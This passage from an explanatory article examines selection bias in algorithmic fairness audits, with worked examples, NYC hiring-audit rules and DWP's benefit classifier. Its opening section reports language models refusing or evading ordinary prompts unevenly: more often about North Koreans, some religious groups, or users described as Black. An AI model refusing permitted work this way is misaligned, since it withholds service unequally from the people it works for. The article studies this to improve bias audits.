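| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | undefined | undefined |

Including the refusals made North Koreans look better treated on every instrument here except HurtLex. The HurtLex ratios rose by accident, because its word list contains "can", which matched "I can't". Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97.

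Most of the falls follow arithmetically from scoring refusals as zero. When an instrument does this, including refusals multiplies its ratio by the share of North Korean prompts that the models answered, divided by the same share for American prompts. The models therefore appear less biased against a group when they refuse more of its prompts. For the actions prompts, the shares are 122/180 and 147/180, so the multiplier is 0.83, which lowers Bias-Lexicon's ratio from 0.98 to the 0.81 in the table.

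Better judges could not have fixed this, because a judge that reads one response at a time cannot detect whether the model refuses another group less often. The Llama judge did flag 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of these it cited the refusal itself as the harm.

Dropping the refusals also changed each model's share of the remaining answers. Each model had received equal numbers of prompts about the two nationalities, but Llama wrote 40 of the 160 remaining feelings answers about Americans and only 17 of the 137 about North Koreans. Llama often began an answer by saying that it was an AI, and the other models rarely did. These disclaimers opened 17.5% of the answers about Americans and 5.8% of those about North Koreans, a gap of about 12 points. If Llama had written a quarter of the answers in both groups, with each model's disclaimer rates unchanged, the gap would have been under 7 points.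 Dropping the refusals therefore accounts for nearly half of a gap that appears to be about how the models phrase their answers.

Small details of the filter can also change an audit's result. The researchers' filter at first missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, because Llama had typed "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Left uncorrected, this error would have lowered the measured refusal rate for North Koreans on the actions prompts from 1.76 to 1.15 times the rate for Americans.

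Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias among answers. This takes almost no extra work and would reveal the 30% refusal rate in the example with 100 prompts. But the bias rates among answers would still be 14% and 40%, and a reader could still conclude that the model is less biased against group 1 whenever it answers. The bias rates therefore need a warning that they describe only the answers.

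The study shows that the blind spot exists but not how common it is, because only one model refused anything. Prompts about North Koreans may also have triggered refusals because of international sanctions. Uneven refusals occur elsewhere too. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model it tested refused most often when the religious group was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists.

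Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that refusals also depend on who seems to be asking. They asked two models, Qwen and Gemma 3, to complete 2,219 sentences, either adding a short profile of the user or writing the instruction in dialect. Qwen never refused, but Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user described as Black than one described as white.

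Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which a filter for outright refusals alone would have counted as answers. The stated Black profile drew 630 evasions, compared with 116 for instructions in African American English and 95 for instructions in standard English with no profile. The drop from 630 to 116 therefore seems to come from leaving out the profile, not from the dialect, although Haq and Saldías call it a "dialect jailbreak". Instructions in Singaporean English drew only 16 evasions, so dialect may matter more there.

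The study also compared how closely each profile's answers matched Wikipedia, but it did not score the refused responses. For 706 of the sentences, Gemma refused some profiles and not others, so the quality scores for different profiles are based partly on different sentences. Haq and Saldías acknowledge this and call it survivorship bias.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

An audit may also leave out cases because nobody knows their value of A. This is routine under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of the automated tools they use in hiring. The audit must report the tool's selection rate for each race and sex category, and the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8.

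The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, tells auditors in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) to leave people of unknown race or sex out of the calculations but to publish how many there were. One of the notice's worked examples includes about 2,600 applicants and omits 250. DCWP's list of common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says auditors may not fill the gaps with imputed or inferred data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that people are therefore left out even if the hiring tool itself infers their race or gender.

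In practice the omissions can be far larger than in the city's example. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found that 83% reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. McCormack and Schwarz, in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, describe an audit that covered 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million others because the applicant's race was unknown.

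Leaving out people who did not disclose their group can distort the groups' selection rates if disclosure depends on the tool's decision or on something related to it. For example, an employer that asks for the information again at interview would get more answers from people the tool had selected. If disclosure depends only on a person's group, each group's selection rate stays correct even if many people are left out.

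Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the tool selects 300 from group 1 and 400 from group 0. In group 0, 90% of selected applicants and 90% of rejected applicants disclose their race. In group 1, 80% of selected applicants and 60% of rejected applicants disclose their race.

| | Selected | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, all applicants | 300 | 700 | 30% |
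| Group 1, race known | 240 | 420 | 36% |
| Group 0, all applicants | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Group 0, race known | 360 | 540 | 40% |
| Race unknown | 100 | 340 | 23% |

The true impact ratio for group 1 is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The published one would be 0.91, which passes.

A reader could spot the problem from the last row of the table. If disclosure were unrelated to the decision within each group, the selection rate among people of unknown race would be an average of the two groups' published rates, between 36% and 40%. It is 23%, so disclosure must depend on the decision in at least one group. A rate inside the range would not rule out such dependence, but the check is easy because the employer knows whom its tool selected. The city's rule requires only the number of applicants of unknown race, not their selection rate.

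There is little evidence on how disclosure varies with both group and outcome. McCormack and Schwarz mention research suggesting that people hesitate to disclose when they don't understand how an employer will use the information, but this doesn't show who hesitates most. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, notes that in some settings whether demographic data is missing depends on the group.

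Tomar also ran simulations that hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the fairness methods being compared. Hiding labels changed which method an audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%. Tomar kept all the labels for measuring the results, so the simulations do not test whether missing labels distort an audit's selection rates. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, on the least favourable assumption about the missing applicants, 70% of impact ratios could be below four-fifths.

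Direct testing could avoid selection bias, because an auditor who invents the applicants knows everyone's race and sex. New York allows such test data only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data, but some of these audits randomly generated the scores instead of getting them from the tool, so they didn't test the tool.

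### Is suburb a collider in a salary audit?

Xu and colleagues argue that collider bias can also affect direct testing. In their example of six employees, described earlier, the predictions depend on suburb. Two of the three white employees get a high prediction, but only one of the three black employees does. Changing only an employee's race never changes the prediction, so what they call the naive situation test detects no discrimination. They attribute this result to suburb being a collider between race and salary.

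Their main theorem concerns the direct effect of A on an outcome Y. Write do(A = a) for setting A to a by intervention, as opposed to observing it. If there are no unrecorded common causes, then

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, the direct causes of Y other than A).

The proof has three steps. Changing an effect of Y does not change Y, so the effects can be ignored. Once the direct causes are fixed, the indirect causes make no difference to Y. Finally, observing the direct causes is as informative as setting them, because nothing unrecorded affects both them and Y. If Y is a person's actual salary, an analyst should therefore compare people with the same education and ignore where they live.

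The audit, however, concerns the classifier's prediction D. Suburb may be an effect of actual salary, but it is a cause of the prediction in any classifier that uses it as an input. The direct causes of D are the classifier's inputs, including suburb, so applying the theorem to D means holding all the inputs fixed, as the naive test does. That test correctly shows that this classifier does not respond to race. The gap between two-thirds and one-third is also real, but it arises because black employees more often live in the suburb with low predictions. Suburb is a proxy here, and holding it fixed blocks a path from race to the prediction instead of opening one.

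The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, the unbiased situation test, averages the classifier's output over suburbs before comparing the races. Write b for the causes of salary, such as education, and c for the suburb. Their formula is

P(D = 1 | A = a, b) = Σ P(D = 1 | A = a, b, c) × P(c), where the sum is over suburbs.

The weight P(c) is the share of the whole population in each suburb, so it is the same for both races. In the example, half of the employees live in each suburb, and the formula gives 1/2 for both white and black employees. The unbiased test therefore also finds no discrimination in the case that motivated it. It always returns the average of the naive test's results across suburbs, so it can never detect a gap in a classifier that ignores race. Recovering the two-thirds and one-third would require weighting by each race's own shares in the two suburbs.

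The experiments nevertheless seem to favour the unbiased test. Xu and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on census data, with a simulated suburb that they generated from race and actual salary. Recall is the share of truly unfair cases that a test detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are truly unfair. These are the results when they audited 1% of the records:

| Classifier | Recall, naive | Recall, unbiased | Precision, naive | Precision, unbiased |
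|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56% | 72% | 80% | 99% |
| Support vector machine | 74% | 89% | 65% | 81% |
| Random forest | 58% | 65% | 87% | 98% |
| Neural network | 68% | 69% | 83% | 97% |

But "truly unfair" here means that people of different races with the same education, hours and so on had different chances of a high *actual* salary. This standard ignores suburb, which favors a test that averages over suburbs. It also measures discrimination by employers, not by the classifier. In 35% of the unfair cases, the test found the random forest's predictions fair, and Xu and colleagues credit the random forest with correcting the unfairness. Cases of this kind also lower the test's recall to 65%, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a test that misses discrimination from a classifier that does not discriminate.

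Collider bias would be a danger if the auditor sorted people by suburb but the classifier did not read it. Suppose a classifier reads only education and predicts a high salary for highly educated employees, who make up half of each race. All the white employees live in one suburb, but only the highly educated black employees earn enough to live there. Within that suburb, the classifier predicts a high salary for 50% of the white employees and 100% of the black employees, even though it does so for 50% of each race across all employees.

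## Deciding whether selection matters and correcting for it

An auditor who has a set of records and wants to compare two groups can work through five steps:

1. Name the question and the target population. "Does the rule use A?" and "Do the groups get different outcomes?" need different data.
2. List every step by which a case enters the data, from the decision to apply to whatever the analyst deleted.
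3. Ask whether inclusion depends on both D (or its causes) and A. If it depends only on A, the flag rate in each group is right. If it depends only on D, the odds ratio is right but the rates may not be.
4. If inclusion depends on both, estimate the selection factor or put limits on it.
5. Report the result for the population it describes.

The choice of target population affects all the later steps. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, argue that it should include at least everyone on whom an organisation uses its model, and sometimes more people. In their example, women know not to apply to a firm because of its past discrimination, so its hires may match its applicants perfectly.

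Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a classifier to score requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. It refers the high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers a year of these requests. DWP compared referral rates using all the requests the model had scored, so a referral did not affect whether a request was in the data. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred.

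An auditor might still question DWP's decision to keep only one request, chosen at random, from each claimant who had made several. People can apply again after staff decline a request, so referred requests may be more likely than other requests to come from people with several, and therefore more likely to be dropped. The distortion is probably small, but DWP could check it by repeating the calculation with every request included.

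DWP also compared how often referrals were correct, meaning that staff then refused to pay. The rate for non-UK nationals was 0.97 times the rate for UK nationals. This comparison covers only referred requests, so it does not measure fraud that the model missed.

For most protected characteristics, DWP stopped at the second step. Claimants can choose whether to answer its equality questions, and fewer than 70% of those with high-risk requests gave a usable answer, so DWP did not use the answers. This avoided a biased comparison but left age as the only protected characteristic in the assessment.

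### When the selected people are the target population

Some audits need no correction for selection. In the study of prosecutors described earlier, the target population is everyone the police arrested, and all of them are in the arrest records.

Gaebler and colleagues define their measure of discrimination for the people whose files reach prosecutors. Weighting the records to resemble the whole county would be a mistake, because it would estimate how prosecutors might treat people whose files will never reach them. The auditor still has to compare similar cases.

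### Weighting each case by the inverse of its retention probability

In the benefit agency whose caseworkers distrusted the minority, the classifier flagged 50% of the claims with files in each group, although the true rates were 50% and 25%. An auditor who knows how likely the agency was to keep each kind of claim can recover the true rates by inverse probability weighting. If the agency keeps one in five claims of some kind, each file of that kind represents five claims on average, so the auditor counts it five times.

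| | Files | Retention probability | Weight | Estimated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, flagged | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 200 |
| A = 1, not flagged | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 200 |
| A = 0, flagged | 60 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 100 |
| A = 0, not flagged | 60 | 0.2 | 5 | 300 |

The estimated flag rates are 200/400 = 50% and 100/400 = 25%. In general, for the files with A = a,

estimated flag rate = (sum of 1/p over flagged files) / (sum of 1/p over all files),

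where p is each file's retention probability.

Mistakes in the probabilities make the estimate wrong. If the agency kept 20% of the majority's unflagged claims but the auditor believed it kept 30%, the estimated flag rate for the majority would be 33%. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If the agency had kept only 2% of those claims, the auditor would expect six files, each counting as 50 claims. Chance could easily produce three or nine files instead, which would change the estimate to 40% or 18%.

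The selection probabilities can be hard to find out. The auditor could divide the number of files by the number of claims for each combination of D and A, but anyone who has those claim counts can calculate the flag rates directly. Weighting is more useful when a written rule sets the probabilities, such as one that keeps a random third of rejected applications. It also helps when the auditor has the counts but needs something that only the files contain, such as whether a claim was fraudulent.

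Sometimes researchers lack the data to estimate the selection probabilities. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) discusses UK Biobank, a health study whose more than 500,000 participants differ from other British people in education, health and age. The study has no individual records of people who did not take part, so researchers cannot estimate the weights.

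Weighting also fails when some cases have no chance of inclusion. In the first example, with 400 claims, the agency kept no files on unflagged claims without a tip. Weighting the existing files can't account for these missing claims, so the weighted flag rate for claims without a tip is still 100%. The auditor needs information from outside the files. If the agency can show that it received 200 claims without a tip, the 100 with no file must all be unflagged, because every flagged claim has a file, and the flag rate is 50%.

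Unrecorded reasons for selection cause a less obvious failure. Suppose that 60 of the majority's 300 unflagged claims are fraudulent. Caseworkers follow hunches that they never write down, and they open files on half of the fraudulent claims and an eighth of the 240 honest ones. This produces 30 files of each kind, and 60 files from 300 claims matches the retention probability of 0.2. The auditor counts every file five times and concludes that half of the unflagged claims are fraudulent, when the true share is a fifth. The flag rate is still correct, because 0.2 is the right average for unflagged claims. But the auditor would badly overestimate how much fraud the classifier misses, and could not detect the error from the files.

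### What an auditor can recover without the probabilities

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that an auditor with only the selected records and a causal graph can recover the true flag rates if and only if the graph implies that selection is independent of D among cases with the same A. If the flag itself affects selection, more data or a better statistical method will not help.

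The proof constructs two populations that fit the graph and produce identical records. For example, an auditor who sees only an archive in which 75% of the claims are flagged cannot tell whether the agency flagged 75% of its claims and kept a random share of all of them, or flagged half and kept 60% of the flagged claims and 20% of the others.

The odds ratio is easier to recover. As the selection factor shows, it survives if selection ignores A among cases with the same D, or ignores D among cases with the same A. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, give a condition that covers more complicated graphs in which A may affect D. First, list every variable that A affects and that in turn affects selection, directly or indirectly, and add S itself to the list. Each variable on the list needs a set of other variables that does one of two things:

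- together with D, it d-separates the variable from A;
- together with A, it d-separates the variable from D.

If any variable on the list has no such set, the odds ratio is not recoverable from the selected records, even among people with the same background characteristics. If they all have one, the auditor can calculate the odds ratio among selected cases that match on the variables in those sets. (To get the odds ratio for the whole population, any of these variables that come before A must also be unrelated to D among cases with the same A.)

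Bareinboim and Pearl apply this to a study of oestrogen and endometrial cancer. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, and women who notice bleeding are more likely to see a doctor, so the study contained too many oestrogen users. Because oestrogen affected selection only through bleeding and the cancer itself, comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio.

The benefit agency could have the same structure. Suppose caseworkers make a home visit to 80% of claimants with a tip and 20% of those without one, and log every visit. The agency keeps a file on every claim with a flag or a visit, and on a quarter of the rest. With 100 claims in each combination of D and A, it has these files:

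| | Tip, flagged | Tip, not flagged | No tip, flagged | No tip, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| No visit | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| All files | 100 | 85 | 100 | 40 |

Among all the files, the flag rate is 54% with a tip and 71% without one, and the odds ratio is 0.47. Among files with a visit, the odds ratio is (80 × 20)/(80 × 20) = 1, and among files without one it is (20 × 20)/(5 × 80) = 1. From these last two odds ratios, the auditor can correctly conclude that flags are independent of tips without knowing any of the retention probabilities. The flag rate is correct at 50% among files with a visit, but it is still wrong among files without one, at 80% when the true rate is also 50%.

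Bareinboim and Pearl also show that knowing how common A is in the population can be enough to recover the rates. The lender who kept every approval but only some rejections provides an example. Its archive contained 150 approvals and 50 rejections for A = 1, and 75 approvals and 75 rejections for A = 0. Suppose the auditor doesn't know what share of the rejections the lender kept, but knows that the two groups sent in equal numbers of applications. If each rejection in the archive stands for k rejections, then

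150 + 50k = 75 + 75k,

so k = 3. This gives 150 rejections for A = 1 and 225 for A = 0, and the true approval rates of 50% and 25%.

Outside data can also help with more complicated selection. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the auditor can recover the flag rates with variables C that make selection independent of D among cases with the same A and C. For each group, the auditor calculates the flag rate at each value of C from the selected records, then averages these rates using the group's true distribution of C, perhaps from a census.

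### How adjusting for more variables can add bias

Adjusting for every variable on record can create a dependence even when no cases are missing. Suppose the agency keeps all 400 claims from the first example and gives each one a priority code, which is "high" if the claim has a flag or a tip. An auditor who compares only high-priority claims sees the same 300 claims that had files in that example, and finds flag rates of 50% with a tip and 100% without one. All the low-priority claims lack both a flag and a tip, so they provide no comparison that could offset the false one.

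The common rule of adjusting only for things that happened before the decision would rule out the priority code, but it isn't enough. Suppose the classifier flags people with irregular wages, and tips come from neighbours who have quarrelled with the claimant. Either problem makes a claimant miss the first interview, which takes place before any flag or tip. The missed interview is then a collider between a cause of D and a cause of A. If irregular wages and quarrels are independent and each affects half of the claimants, adjusting for the missed interview produces the same 50% and 100%.

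Comparing cases with the same A can also open a path if A has causes, as a tip does. In one graph that Bareinboim and colleagues analyse, two variables are enough to recover the rates, but a different set of three is not, because one of these paths remains open.

Another problem arises when A affects the variable. Bareinboim and Pearl give an example in which the odds ratio within levels of such a variable is recoverable but has no causal meaning. If being in the minority makes a home visit more likely, the minority claimants who received a visit are not comparable to the majority claimants who did, because some of the minority claimants would not have received one if they had belonged to the majority.

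Before adding a variable, an auditor should check which paths it would open as well as which it would block. The home visits pass this check because they lie between the tip and the file and are connected to the flag only through selection.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An auditor who cannot estimate the retention probabilities may still know roughly how large they are. If all four lie between a and b, the selection factor is smallest when p(1,1) and p(0,0) equal a and the other two equal b. It is largest when these values are reversed. It therefore lies between (a/b)² and (b/a)². The population's odds ratio is the observed one divided by the selection factor, so

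observed OR × (a/b)² ≤ population OR ≤ observed OR × (b/a)².

Suppose the records show equal flag rates, so the observed odds ratio is 1. The range of possible odds ratios in the population then depends only on b/a, the ratio of the upper bound on the retention probabilities to the lower bound. If every retention probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, the population's odds ratio could be anything from 0.25 to 4. With a flag rate of 50% in both groups' files, the true rates could be 67% and 33%. If the probabilities are between 0.7 and 0.9, the range is about 0.6 to 1.65, and the true rates could be no further apart than 56% and 44%.

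The formula also gives the minimum strength of selection needed to explain an observed gap. To produce an odds ratio of 3 from a population with no dependence, the largest retention probability must be at least √3 (about 1.73) times the smallest. An auditor who is confident that the probabilities are all between 0.7 and 0.9 can therefore conclude that selection does not account for the gap.

Facts about the population can narrow the range considerably. Suppose each group's files contain 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims, and the auditor learns that each group submitted 300 claims. If selection probabilities are between 0.4 and 0.8, each set of 100 files must represent at least 125 submitted claims. Each group's flag rate is therefore between 42% (125/300) and 58% (175/300), and the range for the odds ratio shrinks from 0.25–4 to 0.51–1.96.

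Tudball and colleagues developed this approach for averages, regression slopes and some estimates of causal effects. Their method can use response rates, population averages and knowledge of whether a variable makes people more or less likely to participate. They applied it to the effect of education on income in UK Biobank and obtained informative bounds from relatively few such facts.

When a classifier outputs a score, assumptions about the shape of the scores' distribution can also narrow the range of possible values for the average score. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) reports that assuming a bell curve narrows this range substantially, while a weaker assumption about the shape narrows it less, but still noticeably.

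Error rates are harder to bound than flag rates. Suppose that 500 people out of 10,000 are missing from the records. The records include 4,750 people from group 1. Half of them were flagged, and only 200 have Y = 1. The classifier flagged 160 of those 200, a true positive rate of 80%. If all the missing people belong to group 1, have Y = 1 and were not flagged, including them lowers the group's flag rate only from 50% to 45%, but lowers its true positive rate from 80% to 160/700, or 23%.

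Fawkes and colleagues built a tool that takes a causal graph and a limit on the amount of bias, such as the share of the population missing from the data, and calculates the worst possible value of a fairness measure. On standard fairness datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, having 5% of the population missing and 5% of outcomes mislabelled was enough that the gap could be as large as possible in the worst case.

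This means that the auditor has to supply some knowledge about who is missing. It doesn't mean that missing 5% of the data usually ruins an audit, since the worst case may be absurd. But false assumptions about who is missing are dangerous, because they make the range look narrower than it should be. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that it is clear which later assumption leads to the conclusion.

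### Two methods from 2026

In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (June 2026) proposed a way to bound how badly a model trained on selected patients could perform in the wider population. For example, income and disability might both affect selection, but an analyst might know income for the whole population and disability only for the selected patients. The method weights patients by income in the usual way, then multiplies each weight by a second factor to allow for disability.

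The second factor is a worst case. Suppose that 10% of selected patients with a certain income have a particular combination of features and outcome, but 25% of the disabled patients in that group do. The factor for that combination is 25/10 = 2.5. The method calculates the factor separately for each combination, using the disability status that makes the combination most common. The weighted average of the model's errors is therefore at least as large as the true average in the population.

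This guarantee holds only if the listed variables completely explain selection and every kind of person in the population has some chance of being in the data. The analyst also needs the population mean and variance of each variable that might affect selection. The method uses these to find which variables belong on the list besides those the analyst has already identified, such as income.

The researchers tested the method by simulating selection among 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme. The bound was valid in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the next best method, ordinary inverse probability weighting on the known variables. This comparison favours the new method, because ordinary weighting estimates the true error and should sometimes fall below it. More impressively, the bound exceeded the true error by no more than 0.17 in 95% of cases, measured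 in log loss, where a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69.

They also treated data from one American hospital, MIMIC-IV, as the selected sample and All of Us as the population. The bound was close to the true error for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. But All of Us participants are volunteers, so this tests whether the method works for another dataset, not for the whole country. With small samples or very strong selection, some kinds of patients were missing altogether and the bound could be too low.

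The bound covers a model's average error across everyone, but a fairness audit would also need bounds for subgroups, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. To bound the gap in error between two groups, an auditor would need an upper bound for one and a lower bound for the other.

The other method starts with a corrected estimate and calculates how strong an unrecorded cause of selection would have to be to overturn it. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, published in January 2026, show that the error is at most the product of three quantities:

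- a scale factor that the analyst can calculate from the data;
- a measure of how much the unrecorded cause affects the outcome;
- a measure of how much it affects selection.

If either of the last two is zero, there is no bias. So an unrecorded habit that strongly affects which claims get a file causes no bias if it is unrelated to the flags.

They applied this to the American gender wage gap, using a 2016 survey in which some employed people did not report their wages. Among 297,178 people with college degrees, women earned about 9% less than comparable men before the correction for missing wages and 12% less after it. To reduce the corrected gap to zero, an unrecorded factor would have to explain at least 6.3% of the remaining variation both in wages and in the tendency to report them. Leaving out marital status, the most influential group of recorded variables, changed the estimate by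 about half a percentage point.

The result is good evidence that a gap exists, but weaker evidence about its size. An older correction gave a gap of 14%, so the choice between the two corrections matters almost as much as whether to correct at all. The older method divides by estimated probabilities, so it is unstable when they are small. The new one learns the weights directly. In simulations with a true effect of 1 and 16,000 cases, the new method gave an average estimate of 1.03, compared with 1.06 for the older one and 0.70 with no correction. With 1,000 cases, the older method was slightly more accurate, averaging 1.10 against 1.13 for the new one.

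The method assumes that everyone has some chance of selection and that the recorded variables account for any common causes of group membership and the outcome. It also assumes that the unrecorded cause of selection is unrelated to group membership among people with the same recorded characteristics. This last assumption fails if caseworkers at the benefit agency hold private suspicions more often about the minority, which may be what the auditor is worried about.

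### Drawing a random sample of the excluded cases

If the excluded cases still exist somewhere, looking at a few of them is usually better than any of these methods. In the agency whose true flag rates were 50% and 25%, 200 of the minority's claims and 280 of the majority's have no file. Suppose the auditor draws a quarter of each at random from the classifier's log. On average, 25 of the 50 minority claims and 10 of the 70 majority claims will be flagged. Each sampled claim stands for four, so the estimates are

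A = 1: (100 + 4 × 25)/400 = 50%

A = 0: (60 + 4 × 10)/400 = 25%.

The 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the auditor knew only that the retention probabilities were between 0.2 and 0.6, the bounds on the odds ratio would run from 0.11 to 9. That range includes 1, which would mean no gap, whereas checking 120 claims is enough to establish that there is one. The auditor also doesn't need to know why the agency kept some claims and not others, because the auditor chose the sampling probabilities.

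This requires a complete log of the classifier's outputs and a way to find out A for the sampled claims. Measuring error rates is more expensive, because someone has to investigate claims that nobody would otherwise have checked. DWP already does this by sending staff a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones. It does not tell staff which requests the model referred, which limits the risk that they will find fraud because they expect it.

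DWP combines this sample with high-risk requests "in equal proportions" and reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the combined sample. DWP probably means that it samples the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests. If half of the combined sample were high-risk, its fraud rate would be at least half of the model's, and the ratio could not exceed 2 without reweighting. Sampling both at the same rate gives a selection factor of 1, so DWP could also use the combined sample to compare how much fraud the model misses in different groups, but its fairness assessment reports only the overall figure.

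Even a random sample cannot reveal outcomes that the decision prevented, such as whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. Sampling is impossible if nobody recorded the excluded cases, such as people whom police officers see but do not stop. In both situations, the auditor has to rely on bounds or collect new data.

The auditor should draw the sample, because the audited organisation has an interest in the result and knows more about the cases. Suppose the agency chose which 70 of the majority's excluded claims to hand over, and chose all 40 of the flagged ones. The auditor would estimate the majority's flag rate as (60 + 4 × 40)/400 = 55%, and the classifier would appear to flag the majority slightly more often than the minority, even though every claim the agency handed over was genuine. The same error could occur without dishonesty if staff picked the claims that were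 easiest to find and flagged claims had tidier paperwork.

To prevent this, the auditor can obtain a numbered list of every case the classifier scored and check its length against an independent total, such as the number of payments and refusals, before choosing cases with a random number generator. The organisation should not know which cases the auditor will request. If it can't produce some of them, the auditor should count them as missing and calculate bounds rather than replace them.

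Outside auditors often have much less access than this. In its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withheld details of how widely it uses the model and how complete and representative its data are, citing an exemption in freedom of information law. It may have good reason to hide such details from fraudsters, but it could show them to an auditor in confidence. When IMA (2026), a watchdog for citizens' rights, looked into concerns that the model discriminated against certain nationalities, it sought assurance from DWP that effective safeguards were in place. Such an assurance is weaker evidence than a sample the watchdog had drawn itself.
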